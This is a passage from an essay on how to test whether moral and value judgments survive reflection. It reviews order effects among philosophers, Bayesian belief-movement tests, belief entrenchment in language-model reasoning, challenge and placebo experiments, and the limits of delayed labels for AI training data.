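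Each participant judged two cases in which saving five people from a runaway boxcar kills one other person. One was Switch, where someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack and it kills a man there. The other was either Push, where someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, where someone opens a trapdoor under the victim. Participants saw the two cases in random order and rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

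Half of the participants received instructions to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining different versions of each case. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median times were 98 seconds on the first case and 66 on the second, about twice as long as the other participants took.

| Percentage who gave both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
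|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Order mostly affected the ratings of Switch. People rated it 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, apparently because they matched it to the harsher rating they had just given.

Random assignment makes the two groups in the table comparable. The percentages therefore imply that at least 21% of the people who judged Push and Switch would have answered differently on whether the two acts are equally bad if they had seen the cases in the reverse order. The true share is higher if order affected some people in the opposite direction. None of these people could have discovered the effect of order from their own answers, because each saw only one order.

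The instructions to reflect lowered the share of participants who rated the two acts equally to 39%, compared with 54% among the others. But they did not reduce the influence of order. Philosophers were about as susceptible to order as everyone else, although the sample was large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups.

About 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about these issues before the study, and the order of the cases affected them no less than it affected other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This gap was larger than the one among the remaining philosophers, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Comparisons among philosophers are less reliable because the subgroups were much smaller.

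The wording of a choice had an even stronger effect. Participants also chose between a safe programme and a risky one for dealing with a deadly disease or a nuclear accident. In the first such problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the outcomes were described by how many people would die, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described by how many would be saved.

Some of this may have a rational explanation. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the safe programme look better than the researchers intended. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem, but answers there moved closer to an even split. They allow that some other rational interpretation might explain the results.

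The earlier study *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) first reported order effects of similar size in philosophers and non-philosophers. It also covered cases about moral luck and about harming versus failing to help. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, other researchers have since confirmed these findings.

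The exercise was short, but many of the participants knew these cases well and so had every opportunity to notice the problem. They probably gave honest attention to the arguments about killing one person to save five, but they failed to correct for the effect of having just read another case, which was not one of the arguments they had to weigh.

### How much a rational believer's mind should move

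Economists can judge changes of belief without deciding which arguments should have worked. Their method applies to someone who states her belief as a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. She can't expect her belief to move in a particular direction. If she is 70% sure of something today and expects to be 80% sure tomorrow, she should already be 80% sure. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

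Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test from this property. Let *p* be the person's belief now and *p′* her next belief. Her *movement* is (*p′* − *p*)², summed over all her changes of belief. Her *uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when she is certain. Multiplying out the terms gives, for any single change,

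movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p′*)

For a Bayesian, the expected value of *p′* is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero and her movement equals, on average, the fall in her uncertainty. If she keeps changing her mind without becoming any surer, or becomes very sure with hardly any movement, she is probably not updating correctly.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and says how likely she thinks it is that both will be heads.

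| Tosses | Her belief | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

Her average movement is 3/16. Her uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and ends at zero. If someone else overreacts to a first head by jumping to 90%, his average movement is about 0.45, more than twice what it should be.

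Suppose a woman ignores the first coin. She says 25% both before and after seeing it land, and changes her mind only when someone tells her the final result. Her movement is 9/16 if both coins land heads and 1/16 otherwise, so it averages 3/16 and she passes. The test can't detect that she ignored half of the evidence, because her record is the same as if nobody had shown her the first coin.

The gap is wider when nobody announces the result. If a person's belief stays at 90%, its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero, and therefore equal, however much contrary evidence she has heard. Unjustified confidence would show up if she eventually learned the answers. Suppose she is 90% sure of many claims and half of them turn out false. Her average movement on learning this will be 0.41, against an initial uncertainty of only 0.09. Nobody will ever announce which patient should have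 had the kidney, so a stubborn committee member never faces that correction.

Even when the answers are known, it is much easier to show that a person's beliefs moved too much than that they moved too little. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has an expected movement of 0.25. Her movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, so a single record above 5 is suspicious. A single record can't show too little movement, because a rational person's total can be close to zero. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in one of the many days remaining. If he makes none, a rational observer's belief that he will win rises from 50% to certainty in tiny steps, which add up to almost no movement. A lower limit can be set with 200 records that each start at 50% and end with the truth known. Their total movement should be about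 50, and a total below 14.6 would be grounds for doubt.

People often revise their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined probabilities that more than 3,000 forecasters gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Response noise may contribute, because random errors add movement without adding certainty. This noise makes a stubborn person even harder to detect, since careless reporting could raise the movement in her record to about the justified amount.

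### Language models that become surer of their first answer

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same property to the reasoning of language models. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A separate model read the reasoning and scored how strongly each step supported a given answer, from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope *M* in

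change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant + error

*M* should be zero for a Bayesian, whose starting belief doesn't predict the direction of the next change. When it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low.

When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on scientific papers and 0.103 on the opinions. A score of 0.1 means that if a model starts at 0.7 on one question and 0.3 on another, the gap of 0.4 grows to about 0.44 after one step. If the gap kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 0.64 after five steps. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. The score averaged 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it.

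He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, but they use the term for moving further towards one's starting position. The surgeon's position doesn't change.

A positive score might also arise because a model begins with a cautious sentence and states its view plainly only at the end. Its wording would then become more confident while its assessment hardly changed. The forecasting results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because the combinations with larger scores tended to make less accurate predictions. That comparison doesn't prove that the drift caused the errors, and He and colleagues did not establish the same relation for scientific papers. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

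The score has the same gap as Augenblick and Rabin's test. If a model never changes its belief about anything, every change is zero, the slope is zero and the model gets a perfect score. This is no coincidence. When the starting beliefs average 0.5, the formulas imply that

average movement − average fall in uncertainty = −2 × *M* × variance of the starting beliefs

so the two tests detect the same departures with opposite signs.

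| Typical pattern | Movement minus fall in uncertainty | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs evidence correctly | Zero | Zero |
| Drifts further towards the starting view | Negative | Positive |
| Drifts back towards 50% | Positive | Negative |
| Never moves | Zero | Zero |

He and colleagues studied only changes that came from a model's own reasoning, and they suggest testing responses to outside evidence next. That would help only if the tests included evidence that ought to change the answer, because otherwise a model that ignored all evidence would still score perfectly.

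### Checking that the person can be moved

Before trusting a negative result, laboratory scientists normally run the same test on a positive control, a sample they know should give a positive result. If the control also comes out negative, the test isn't working. Researchers could use something similar for judgments.

They would first ask the surgeon which considerations should matter to a choice between two patients, before he knows how they will use his answers. Suppose he agrees that a much lower chance of surviving the operation should count against a patient, however long she has waited. Some weeks later, among other cases, he reads about the same two patients, except that the one who has waited longer now has a poor chance of survival. He also rates how strongly he favours her from 0 to 100, because a consideration can weaken his preference without reversing it. If his rating drops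 from 90 to 60, his judgment can respond to a consideration against her. If it stays at 90, we learn very little from his view having survived five earlier arguments.

Changing her chance of survival makes this a new question, so a different answer wouldn't count against his original judgment. The change tests whether he responds to considerations of this kind at all.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could help. Suppose half of the people whose view survives several challenges weighed them properly and half are entrenched, and the control moves 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Then about 82% of the people it moves will have weighed the earlier challenges properly, compared with about 11% of those it doesn't move.

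The control has to resemble the challenges. The surgeon may respond readily to medical facts and still dismiss any argument about fairness, especially one from a colleague he dislikes. To test that, researchers would need an argument he has already accepted in another context. He must also not have applied it to this case yet, because a consideration he has already taken into account should not move him again.

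People may also change their judgments for the wrong reason. Having said that survival should matter, the surgeon may lower his rating just to look consistent. A long gap between the two questions and plenty of unrelated cases would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Researchers could also vary factors that he agreed should *not* matter, such as the order of the cases, and check that his ratings stay the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman came close to this, but they assumed philosophers would reject the influence of order and didn't ask them beforehand.

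A positive control also avoids part of the trouble with Brandt's test. Brandt wanted to keep value judgments out, so he let a fact's effect on a desire determine whether the fact was relevant. Here the person decides what is relevant in advance, by his own values. An alcoholic who agrees that liver damage is a strong reason to stop drinking, and whose craving is no weaker after he learns that his own liver is failing, fails by his own standard. The cellist never said that any fact about cellos should make her love hers less, so her constancy isn't a failure. (The alcoholic may well judge correctly that he should stop. In that case his desire fails the control and his judgment passes it.)

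### Values that perhaps no argument should move

The main objection is that people are right to hold some values regardless of argument. A woman who thinks it is wrong to torture people for fun should not give up that view because a clever stranger makes a case she can't immediately answer. It may be a basic value for her, one she holds for no further reason. If she says that no consideration would count against it, there is nothing to use as a control, and it would be absurd to treat her firmness as a defect.

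But the control requires only that judgments that depend on a basic value change when the relevant facts do. The value itself can stay fixed. Ana may hold fairness as a basic value, and she favours one patient because that patient has waited longer. If she learned that the other patient had been ill for seven years and had joined the list late because of a clerical error, fairness would give her a reason to reconsider. If her support for the first patient didn't weaken at all, we would wonder whether it had much to do with fairness.

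Most judgments about particular cases depend on something else in this way, so a person can't protect every verdict by calling it basic. If Ben said that waiting time is simply what matters to him, we could still ask whether six minutes on the list would count as much as six years, or whether time on the list would matter if patients could buy an earlier place. His answers would supply considerations to use in a control, unless he insisted that nothing about the patients or the list would make a difference.

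If he did insist on that, a researcher should record the judgment as untested rather than as having passed a test. The same applies to the woman's view of torture. Her view may be completely sound, but its survival doesn't make it sound, since a cruel value learned as early and held as firmly would also survive.

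## Testing a judgment with information and argument

Researchers can test a judgment by giving the person information or arguments that might change it. They can't present every relevant argument, but those they present are a sample of the set *I*, so the person's answers give direct evidence about stability under reflection. The quality of that evidence depends on what the researchers compare the answers with and how they choose the arguments.

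### How a challenge test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people who favour the patient who has waited longer would still do so after considering what ten more years of life would mean to the other patient. She records each participant's judgment, then randomly divides the participants into two groups. One group reads the argument and restates it so that she can check they understood it. The other reads an equally long text that is irrelevant to the choice. Everyone then judges the same case again.

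She needs the comparison group because some people change their answers anyway. Say 14% of that group reverse, and 24% of the people who read the argument. The difference of 10 points slightly understates the effect of the argument, because response noise can hide a change of mind as well as imitate one. If *c* is the reversal rate with the challenge, *n* is the rate without it, and all of *n* is noise, then

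share overturned by the argument = (*c* − *n*) / (1 − 2*n*)

which here is 0.10 / 0.72, or about 14%. Only about half of the people who reversed after reading the argument did so because of it. The researcher can't tell which half, so a single challenge gives a reasonable estimate for a group and a poor one for any member of it.

The formula assumes that the argument doesn't affect how carefully people answer, but it may well do so for Chloe. If she ticked a box without thinking the first time, the argument might simply get her attention, and she would then give the answer she always gives when she thinks. Her record would show a reversal even though her considered view hadn't changed. Asking everyone twice before presenting the argument would identify many people like her, since their first two answers would often differ.

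### Conflicts between choices and principles

Economists have run tests like this for decades, inspired by a disagreement between the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Maurice Allais. The two disagreed about choices like these, in which one of 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
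| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million, but prefer D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore outcomes that don't depend on their choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Savage himself violated the principle when he first saw a problem of this kind. He then reversed one of his two choices, and wrote in 1954 that in doing so "I have corrected an error." Allais thought Savage's original choices were not a mistake.

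Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this sort, presented each person with an argument against what they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. Few changed their choices, and violating Savage's principle remained the most common pattern. This suggests that the choices were not just careless errors, although the sample was small and some people may not have followed the argument.

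In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) challenged people's choices by showing them where those choices conflicted. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between investments for an imagined retirement, and presented the same decision in different forms. For example, a gamble took place in two stages in one form, while another form gave only the overall odds. When a student chose the riskier investment in one form and the safer one in the other, they showed the student both choices together and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. The student could then change either choice, both or neither.

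About half of these prompts involved pairs of choices that were already consistent. Benjamin and colleagues call these placebos, and they work like the comparison group above. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistent choices led to a revision 46.0% of the time and consistent ones only 1.9%.

So students rarely changed an answer just because someone asked them to look at it again. But the placebos can't rule out that students only wanted to appear consistent, because such students would also revise the inconsistent pairs and leave the others alone. Better evidence against this explanation comes from a principle that tells people to ignore what might have happened instead. Violations of this principle did not become rarer in either session, although students who only wanted to appear consistent should have removed them along with the rest.

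By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. Circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%. The estimated variance of the students' response errors had fallen by 70%. Their average willingness to take risks showed no systematic change, though that estimate was imprecise. The procedure seems mainly to have removed noise and confusion. The students received no argument for taking more or less risk, so their revised choices could be perfectly consistent and still change if someone explained how long retirement savings have to last.

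Benjamin and colleagues explicitly connect their work to idealized preferences, assuming that revised choices are closer than first choices to what a person would want after full deliberation and without cognitive errors. They acknowledge that coming nearer to ideal conditions may not bring someone nearer to the ideal preference. For example, after hearing three arguments, a person might favour one patient, even though after hearing a fourth they would favour the other, who has waited longer. Repeating the procedure showed no sign of choices moving one way and then back within a session, but the repetitions added no new arguments.

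### Letting people give up the principle

When a judgment conflicts with a principle, reflective equilibrium allows a person to revise either. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave participants in an experiment the same freedom. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, general rules for choosing between lotteries, and asked whether they wanted each rule to determine their choices or preferred to choose for themselves. The rules included transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Participants then chose among lotteries for real money. Whenever their choices violated a rule they had adopted, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict unresolved.

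Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered people a deliberately silly opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. On average, people adopted about 85% of the sensible rules and about 10% of the opposites. Adopting a sensible rule didn't make them any less likely to violate it.

| How people dealt with a conflict | Sensible rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
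|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or changed their choices without removing the conflict | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices that people corrected once they noticed them. The last column is a reason for some caution, because in a fifth of cases people also changed their choices to fit a rule designed to be unappealing. People who adopted such rules were unusual, but the figures were similar, at 40% and 19%, among those who had adopted both a rule and its opposite. Some of the revisions in favour of sensible rules may therefore reflect a willingness to go along with any rule on the screen.

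In an online version with 500 people, this problem dominated the results. The study tested only the independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's principle. While 75% of people adopted independence, only 25% adopted its opposite. But when their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, 31% changed their choices to fit it, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Roughly equal shares dropped each rule. Without the opposite rule for comparison, the 31% who changed their choices to fit independence would have looked like good evidence that people were correcting their mistakes.

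Nielsen and Rehbeck also gave the online participants puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while people who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Those who changed their choices first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule. Quick agreement may reflect a strong preference for the rule, but people deferring to it would probably also be quick.

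*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes two approaches in this small literature. Nielsen and Rehbeck obtain people's agreement to a principle in the abstract before any conflict appears. The other approach confronts people with the principle directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that prior agreement reduces embarrassment, because the participant is in effect receiving her own advice, not an expert's. However, they represented lotteries as coloured circles, and they concede that they can't reliably separate people who reject a rule from people who don't understand it. An argument about a specific choice is usually easier to follow.

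### Asking people to think harder

None of the economists' challenges involved much unaided thought. Philosophers have tested the effects of such thought because of a dispute about surveys. Researchers sometimes find that ordinary people disagree with philosophers about a famous thought experiment, or that irrelevant details affect ordinary people's answers. Some philosophers reply that the respondents answered too quickly and that only careful judgments count.

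*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tried to make people judge cases more carefully. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago and happens to be right. Most philosophers say she doesn't know the time. The other cases were about whether one can know something without believing it, whether the side effects of a decision affect what we say the decision-maker knew, and whom a name refers to.

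Kneer and colleagues ran five experiments with just over 1,800 people. One group read a case and answered. A second had to wait 40 to 60 seconds and was told to read carefully and imagine variations. A third expected double pay for a correct answer, a fourth knew they would have to explain their answer in detail, and a fifth solved a mathematical puzzle first.

The prompts had almost no effect. Kneer and colleagues compare prompted with unprompted participants 18 times and report two differences, both in a repetition of the clock case. Their tests support only one of these differences. Participants who expected double pay were more likely to say that Wanda knew the time, which took them further from the philosophers' view (*p* = 0.004). For those who expected to explain their answer, *p* was 0.15. If no prompt had any effect, at least one of 18 independent comparisons would still give a *p*-value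 of 0.004 or lower about 7% of the time. In the first experiment on the clock, participants who expected double pay had seemed to lean the other way, so chance is a plausible explanation.

People who took longer without being asked to didn't answer differently either, and on the whole neither did people who said they enjoyed analytical thinking.

The results count against the idea that a little more effort would lead ordinary people to adopt the philosophers' view. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone's judgment was stable under reflection, because each participant gave only one verdict and the experiments compare groups. If a prompt had led 20% of people to change from "knows" to "doesn't know" and another 20% to change the other way, the percentages would have stayed the same. The groups in the first experiment also had fewer than 40 members each, so the difference between any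 two of them has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

Reflection in these experiments also meant only attention and effort, which Kneer and colleagues call the "thin" conception. Nobody received a new fact or argument. Ben could spend an extra minute on his form every Monday and still not consider what ten more years are worth to the person who lives them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions to consider arguments on both sides did change people's answers. Their cases were different, but the contrast suggests that what people think about matters as well as how hard they think.

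Antti Kauppinen argued in 2007 that researchers can find out what people would say on reflection only by talking with them, varying the examples, drawing out the implications of their answers and asking for their reasons. He considered this the Socratic method rather than experiment, but the two can overlap. Nielsen and Rehbeck describe a 1968 study in which Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed people's inconsistent choices with them and then let them revise those choices. Conversation makes misunderstandings easier to detect, but it is slow, differs from one participant to the next and gives the researcher many chances to steer the answers.

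Excluding people who fail a comprehension check can also bias the results. Kneer and colleagues discarded 626 people, about a quarter of those who took part, mostly for failing a test of attention or comprehension. Leaving such people out of a challenge test is reasonable, because someone who misread an argument hasn't had her judgment tested by it. But people may read an argument less carefully when they dislike its conclusion. If researchers drop everyone who does this, the remaining sample will look more open to argument than the original group was. Researchers can avoid this by reporting how many people failed the check and classing their judgments as untested.

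### Reflective judgments as data for machines

A challenge test takes much longer than a quick rating, so a value learner will never have many challenge test results. Owain Evans and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2018 report, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They proposed collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, and training a model to predict what people would say if they took their time. They tried this with political statements that people judged true or false, and with back-of-the-envelope estimation problems. They concluded that their dataset had serious limitations, and wrote the report partly to help others avoid their mistakes.

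These questions have right answers, so researchers can check whether slow judgments are better than fast ones. They can't do this for the case of the two kidney patients. If reflection in that case consists only of extra time, even a model that predicts the slow judgments perfectly will predict only what people think after more thought, which may still be very different from what they would think after hearing the best objection.

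In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) came closer to the comparison of reasons. In a trial with 500 Americans, a chatbot asked people how an AI model should respond to difficult requests and helped them state the values behind their answers. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. These verdicts become arrows in a "moral graph", each pointing towards the value that people considered wiser.

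An arrow records what raters think of someone else's change in values, which is useful because they have to consider whether the new value improves on the old one. It doesn't show that people who hold the old value would make the change if they heard the reasons for it. A good story can also make many changes sound wise. For example, one story might describe a doctor who learns to look beyond a patient's place in the queue to the years of life at stake, while another describes a doctor who learns that patients can endure a long wait only if they trust the queue. Researchers could check for this effect by showing each story to a different half of the raters. If 70% of each half thought that the doctor had become wiser, their answers would mostly reflect the storytelling.

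### Thirty challenges and no reversal

Back on the hospital committee, suppose that Ana faces 30 challenges to her view about the kidney, drawn at random from some large collection, and keeps her view every time. Let *q* be the share of challenges in the collection that would overturn it. The chance that none of the 30 does so is (1 − *q*)³⁰, which is 5% when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If *q* were higher than about 9.5%, she would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 30 without a reversal. This is what we mean by 95% confidence that the reversal rate is below 9.5%.

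| Challenges survived without a reversal | Upper limit on the reversal rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

We learn far more from 30 challenges than from five, but 30 still fall well short of covering the whole set *I*. In a collection of 1,000 arguments, 90 could overturn her judgment without exceeding the limit. If only one argument could overturn it, 30 random draws would miss that argument 97% of the time, and she would have to hear 950 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of hearing it.

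Random sampling is therefore a bad way to look for a rare but decisive argument. The researcher could instead ask the people who best defend choosing the other patient for their strongest case. A judgment that survived that case would be more impressive than one that survived 30 ordinary arguments, but the result couldn't be used to estimate a percentage, because the defenders didn't choose their arguments at random. It makes sense to use both methods and report the results separately. Neither method covers arguments that nobody has thought of yet, and Rawls's ideal of considering all reasonable arguments presumably includes some of those.

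The calculation also requires the challenges to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Thirty passages might contain only six arguments, each worded five ways. If a person responds the same way to every wording of an argument, she has effectively faced only six challenges, and the limit rises from 9.5% to 39%. Arguments can also be more persuasive in combination. Ana might resist each of 30 considerations alone but change her judgment when given two together, and there are 435 possible pairs.

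People also get tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity with a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version that charged people a dollar to choose for themselves, and so gave them more conflicts to resolve, the share rose from 33% to 65%. If something similar happened to Ana, her later answers would be weak evidence, because by the twentieth challenge she might be keeping her view just to finish the session.

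Spreading the challenges over several weeks would reduce fatigue. Another option is to give one challenge to each of 30 people who share Ana's view. The limit then applies to how often such challenges overturn the view among people like them, not to Ana in particular. Even if one in twenty such people would abandon the view at the slightest objection, the 30 might include none of them.

Response noise can make a stable view look unstable. Someone with a perfectly stable view who ticks the wrong box 5% of the time has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30 answers. Failing her for one slip would be unreasonable, but allowing a single reversal raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%, since that reversal might have been real.

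### Choosing the challenges

All of these figures refer to one collection of challenges, so whoever compiles it strongly influences the result. If it contains only arguments for the patient who would gain more years, the test measures how persuasive those arguments are. Ben and Dev would both switch, but Dev would switch back as soon as he heard the case for fairness, while Ben would keep his new answer. A one-sided test would miss this difference because it ends before Dev hears that case.

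An argument's persuasiveness is also a poor measure of its quality, as the experiments on persuasion by AI models illustrated. Someone therefore has to check the facts in every challenge beforehand, which is easier for a prepared text than for a live conversation.

The usual remedy for one-sidedness is to present both sides, ideally with each case written by people who believe it and with a chance for each side to reply to the other. This would make Dev and Ben easier to tell apart. But one side may have the better writer, and giving both sides equal space suggests that their cases are about equally strong. When nearly all the good arguments support one answer, a balanced presentation misleads people about what they would find if they looked into the question properly.

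A person also has to hear one side first, and the order may affect her judgment. Researchers can randomize the order and compare the groups, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did, but this doesn't show which people's judgments depend on the order. Testing one person in both orders doesn't work well either, because she has already heard both sides before the second round begins.

Deference to the experimenter may be the hardest influence to remove. A participant who reads a long argument against her view can reasonably suspect that the researcher wants her to give it up. Benjamin and colleagues, like Nielsen and Rehbeck, let participants leave everything unchanged. Nielsen and Rehbeck also point out that Slovic and Tversky saw few revisions even after telling people directly what was wrong with their choices, so participants don't always give in.

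A direct check for deference would use the idea behind the opposite rules. Some participants would read a bad argument with the same length and confident tone as the real one, for instance that the patient who has waited longer should lose because her surname comes later in the alphabet. If 20% give up their view after the bad argument and 47% after the real one, deference could explain nearly half of the reversals. The comparison is only approximate, because the bad argument may be so obviously bad that people ignore an experimenter they would otherwise defer to.

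Deference can also go unnoticed when it favours the original judgment. A participant who thinks the researcher admires people who stand by their convictions may keep her view through every challenge, and her record will look like Ana's. The positive control described earlier helps, because she would have to recognise which considerations ought to move her. Hiding the researcher's opinion also helps, though participants will still guess at it from the arguments.

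## What a delayed label certifies

A good challenge takes a long time to write and check, and participants may defer to whoever wrote it. Repeating the original question a month later takes much less work. A developer collecting training data for an AI system might therefore hope to rely on *delayed labels*, judgments collected some time after a person first saw or judged the item. What such a label can certify depends on how the developer uses it. The developer can replace the first answer with it, use it to check the first answer, or wait to collect it until the person knows how things turned out.

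### Replacing the first label

In the simplest version, an annotator judges the two kidney patients in March and again in April, without seeing her March answer, and the developer stores only her April answer. That answer shows at most which patient she favoured in April. It doesn't show that her judgment persisted, because nobody compared the two answers.

The April label is better than the March one only if she judged under better conditions in April. Suppose she was angry when she filled in the March form because she had just read about a rich man who bought his way up a waiting list. A month is probably long enough for the anger to fade. If instead she was hurrying to finish 200 items by five o'clock, waiting helps only if she has more time in April. Every week Chloe does something else while she fills in the form, so her later forms are no more careful than her earlier ones.

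### Keeping only labels that repeat

The developer can instead compare the two answers, keeping the label if they match and discarding it if they differ. A kept label then supports the claim that the person gave the same answer on both dates.

Requiring the same answer on two dates also removes a lot of response noise. If someone with a fixed view ticks the wrong box 10% of the time, independently on each date, her answers match 82% of the time, and only 1.2% of the matching pairs are wrong. The developer loses 18% of the labels but cuts the error rate by a factor of about eight.

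Memory weakens this benefit. Suppose 30% of annotators remember what they ticked and tick it again without thinking. More answers would match (87%), but 4.2% of the matching pairs would be wrong, because a remembered mistake looks the same as a confirmed view. Keswani and colleagues made repeats less recognisable by shuffling the patients' features, but a memorable story is much harder to disguise.

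The filter also removes hard cases, since people's answers to these vary more. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 20%. About 98% of the easy labels repeat but only 68% of the hard ones, so the hard questions shrink from 50% of the data to 41%. If the developer requires five identical answers, they shrink to about 26%. Developers usually need people's judgment most on hard questions.

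Keeping only repeated labels also removes people who changed their minds for good reasons, and this can reverse the overall result. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators favour the patient who has waited longer and 40 favour the patient who would gain more years. Over the next month, 15 of the 60 come across a good argument and switch, and nobody switches the other way. Now 55 favour the patient who would gain more years. But among the annotators who repeated their label, 45 favour the patient who has waited longer and 40 favour the other. The filtered data show a majority for a view that most annotators now reject, and they exclude the only 15 people known to have thought about the question in between.

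Finally, a dataset of repeated labels describes only the people who came back. Of the 1,227 participants who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. People who return may be more conscientious than those who don't, or more in need of the 12 dollars an hour.

### A thousand judgments

To see how much a delay and a challenge might each contribute, suppose a developer has 1,000 judgments of four kinds: *robust* ones like Ana's, which would survive reflection; entrenched ones like the surgeon's; inert ones like Ben's; and *unsettled* ones like Dev's. The developer first keeps the judgments that people repeat after a delay, then challenges those and keeps the ones that survive.

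| | Robust | Entrenched | Inert | Unsettled | Total | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 100 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Pass rate, delay | 95% | 95% | 90% | 50% | | |
| After the delay | 285 | 95 | 360 | 100 | 840 | 34% |
| Pass rate, challenge | 90% | 90% | 30% | 40% | | |
| After the challenge | 256.5 | 85.5 | 108 | 40 | 490 | 52% |

The delay raises the share of robust judgments by only four percentage points. It also raises the share of inert judgments, from 40% to 43%, because it mostly removes unsettled ones. A label that has passed the delay is therefore more likely to be inert than robust.

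Failing the delay is more informative than passing it. Of the 160 judgments that fail, 100 are unsettled and only 15 are robust. A developer could reasonably use a delay to find labels that need review, even though it does little to certify the rest.

If the developer used only the challenge, 560 judgments would survive, of which 48% would be robust. The challenge therefore accounts for most of the separation between robust and inert judgments. Robust judgments survive it at three times the rate of inert ones (90% against 30%), but they survive the delay at only 1.06 times the rate. It would take about 20 delays to separate the two kinds as well as one challenge does, even if each delay worked as well as the first, and by then 64% of the robust judgments would have failed too.

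Robust judgments outnumber entrenched ones 3 to 1 at the start, and the ratio stays the same after the delay and after the challenge because both kinds pass each test at the same rate. Repeating either test won't change the ratio. A positive control would raise it to 13.5 to 1, under the earlier assumption that the control moves 90% of people who weigh arguments and 20% of those who don't.

These figures depend on the assumed pass rates. Over several years, more people would come across an argument they had missed, and if only half of the inert judgments survived the wait, 42% of the surviving judgments would be robust. A delay distinguishes robust judgments from inert ones only to the extent that something during it makes people reconsider.

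### Asking again once the consequences are known

A developer can make sure that something happens between two ratings by asking for the second after the person has learned the outcome. For example, a user rates a chatbot's advice, acts on it, sees the result and rates the advice again, and the developer keeps the later rating. At most, that rating shows that she approved or disapproved of the advice knowing the consequences she saw. Time has passed, but she also has new information, so the second rating is partly a challenge.

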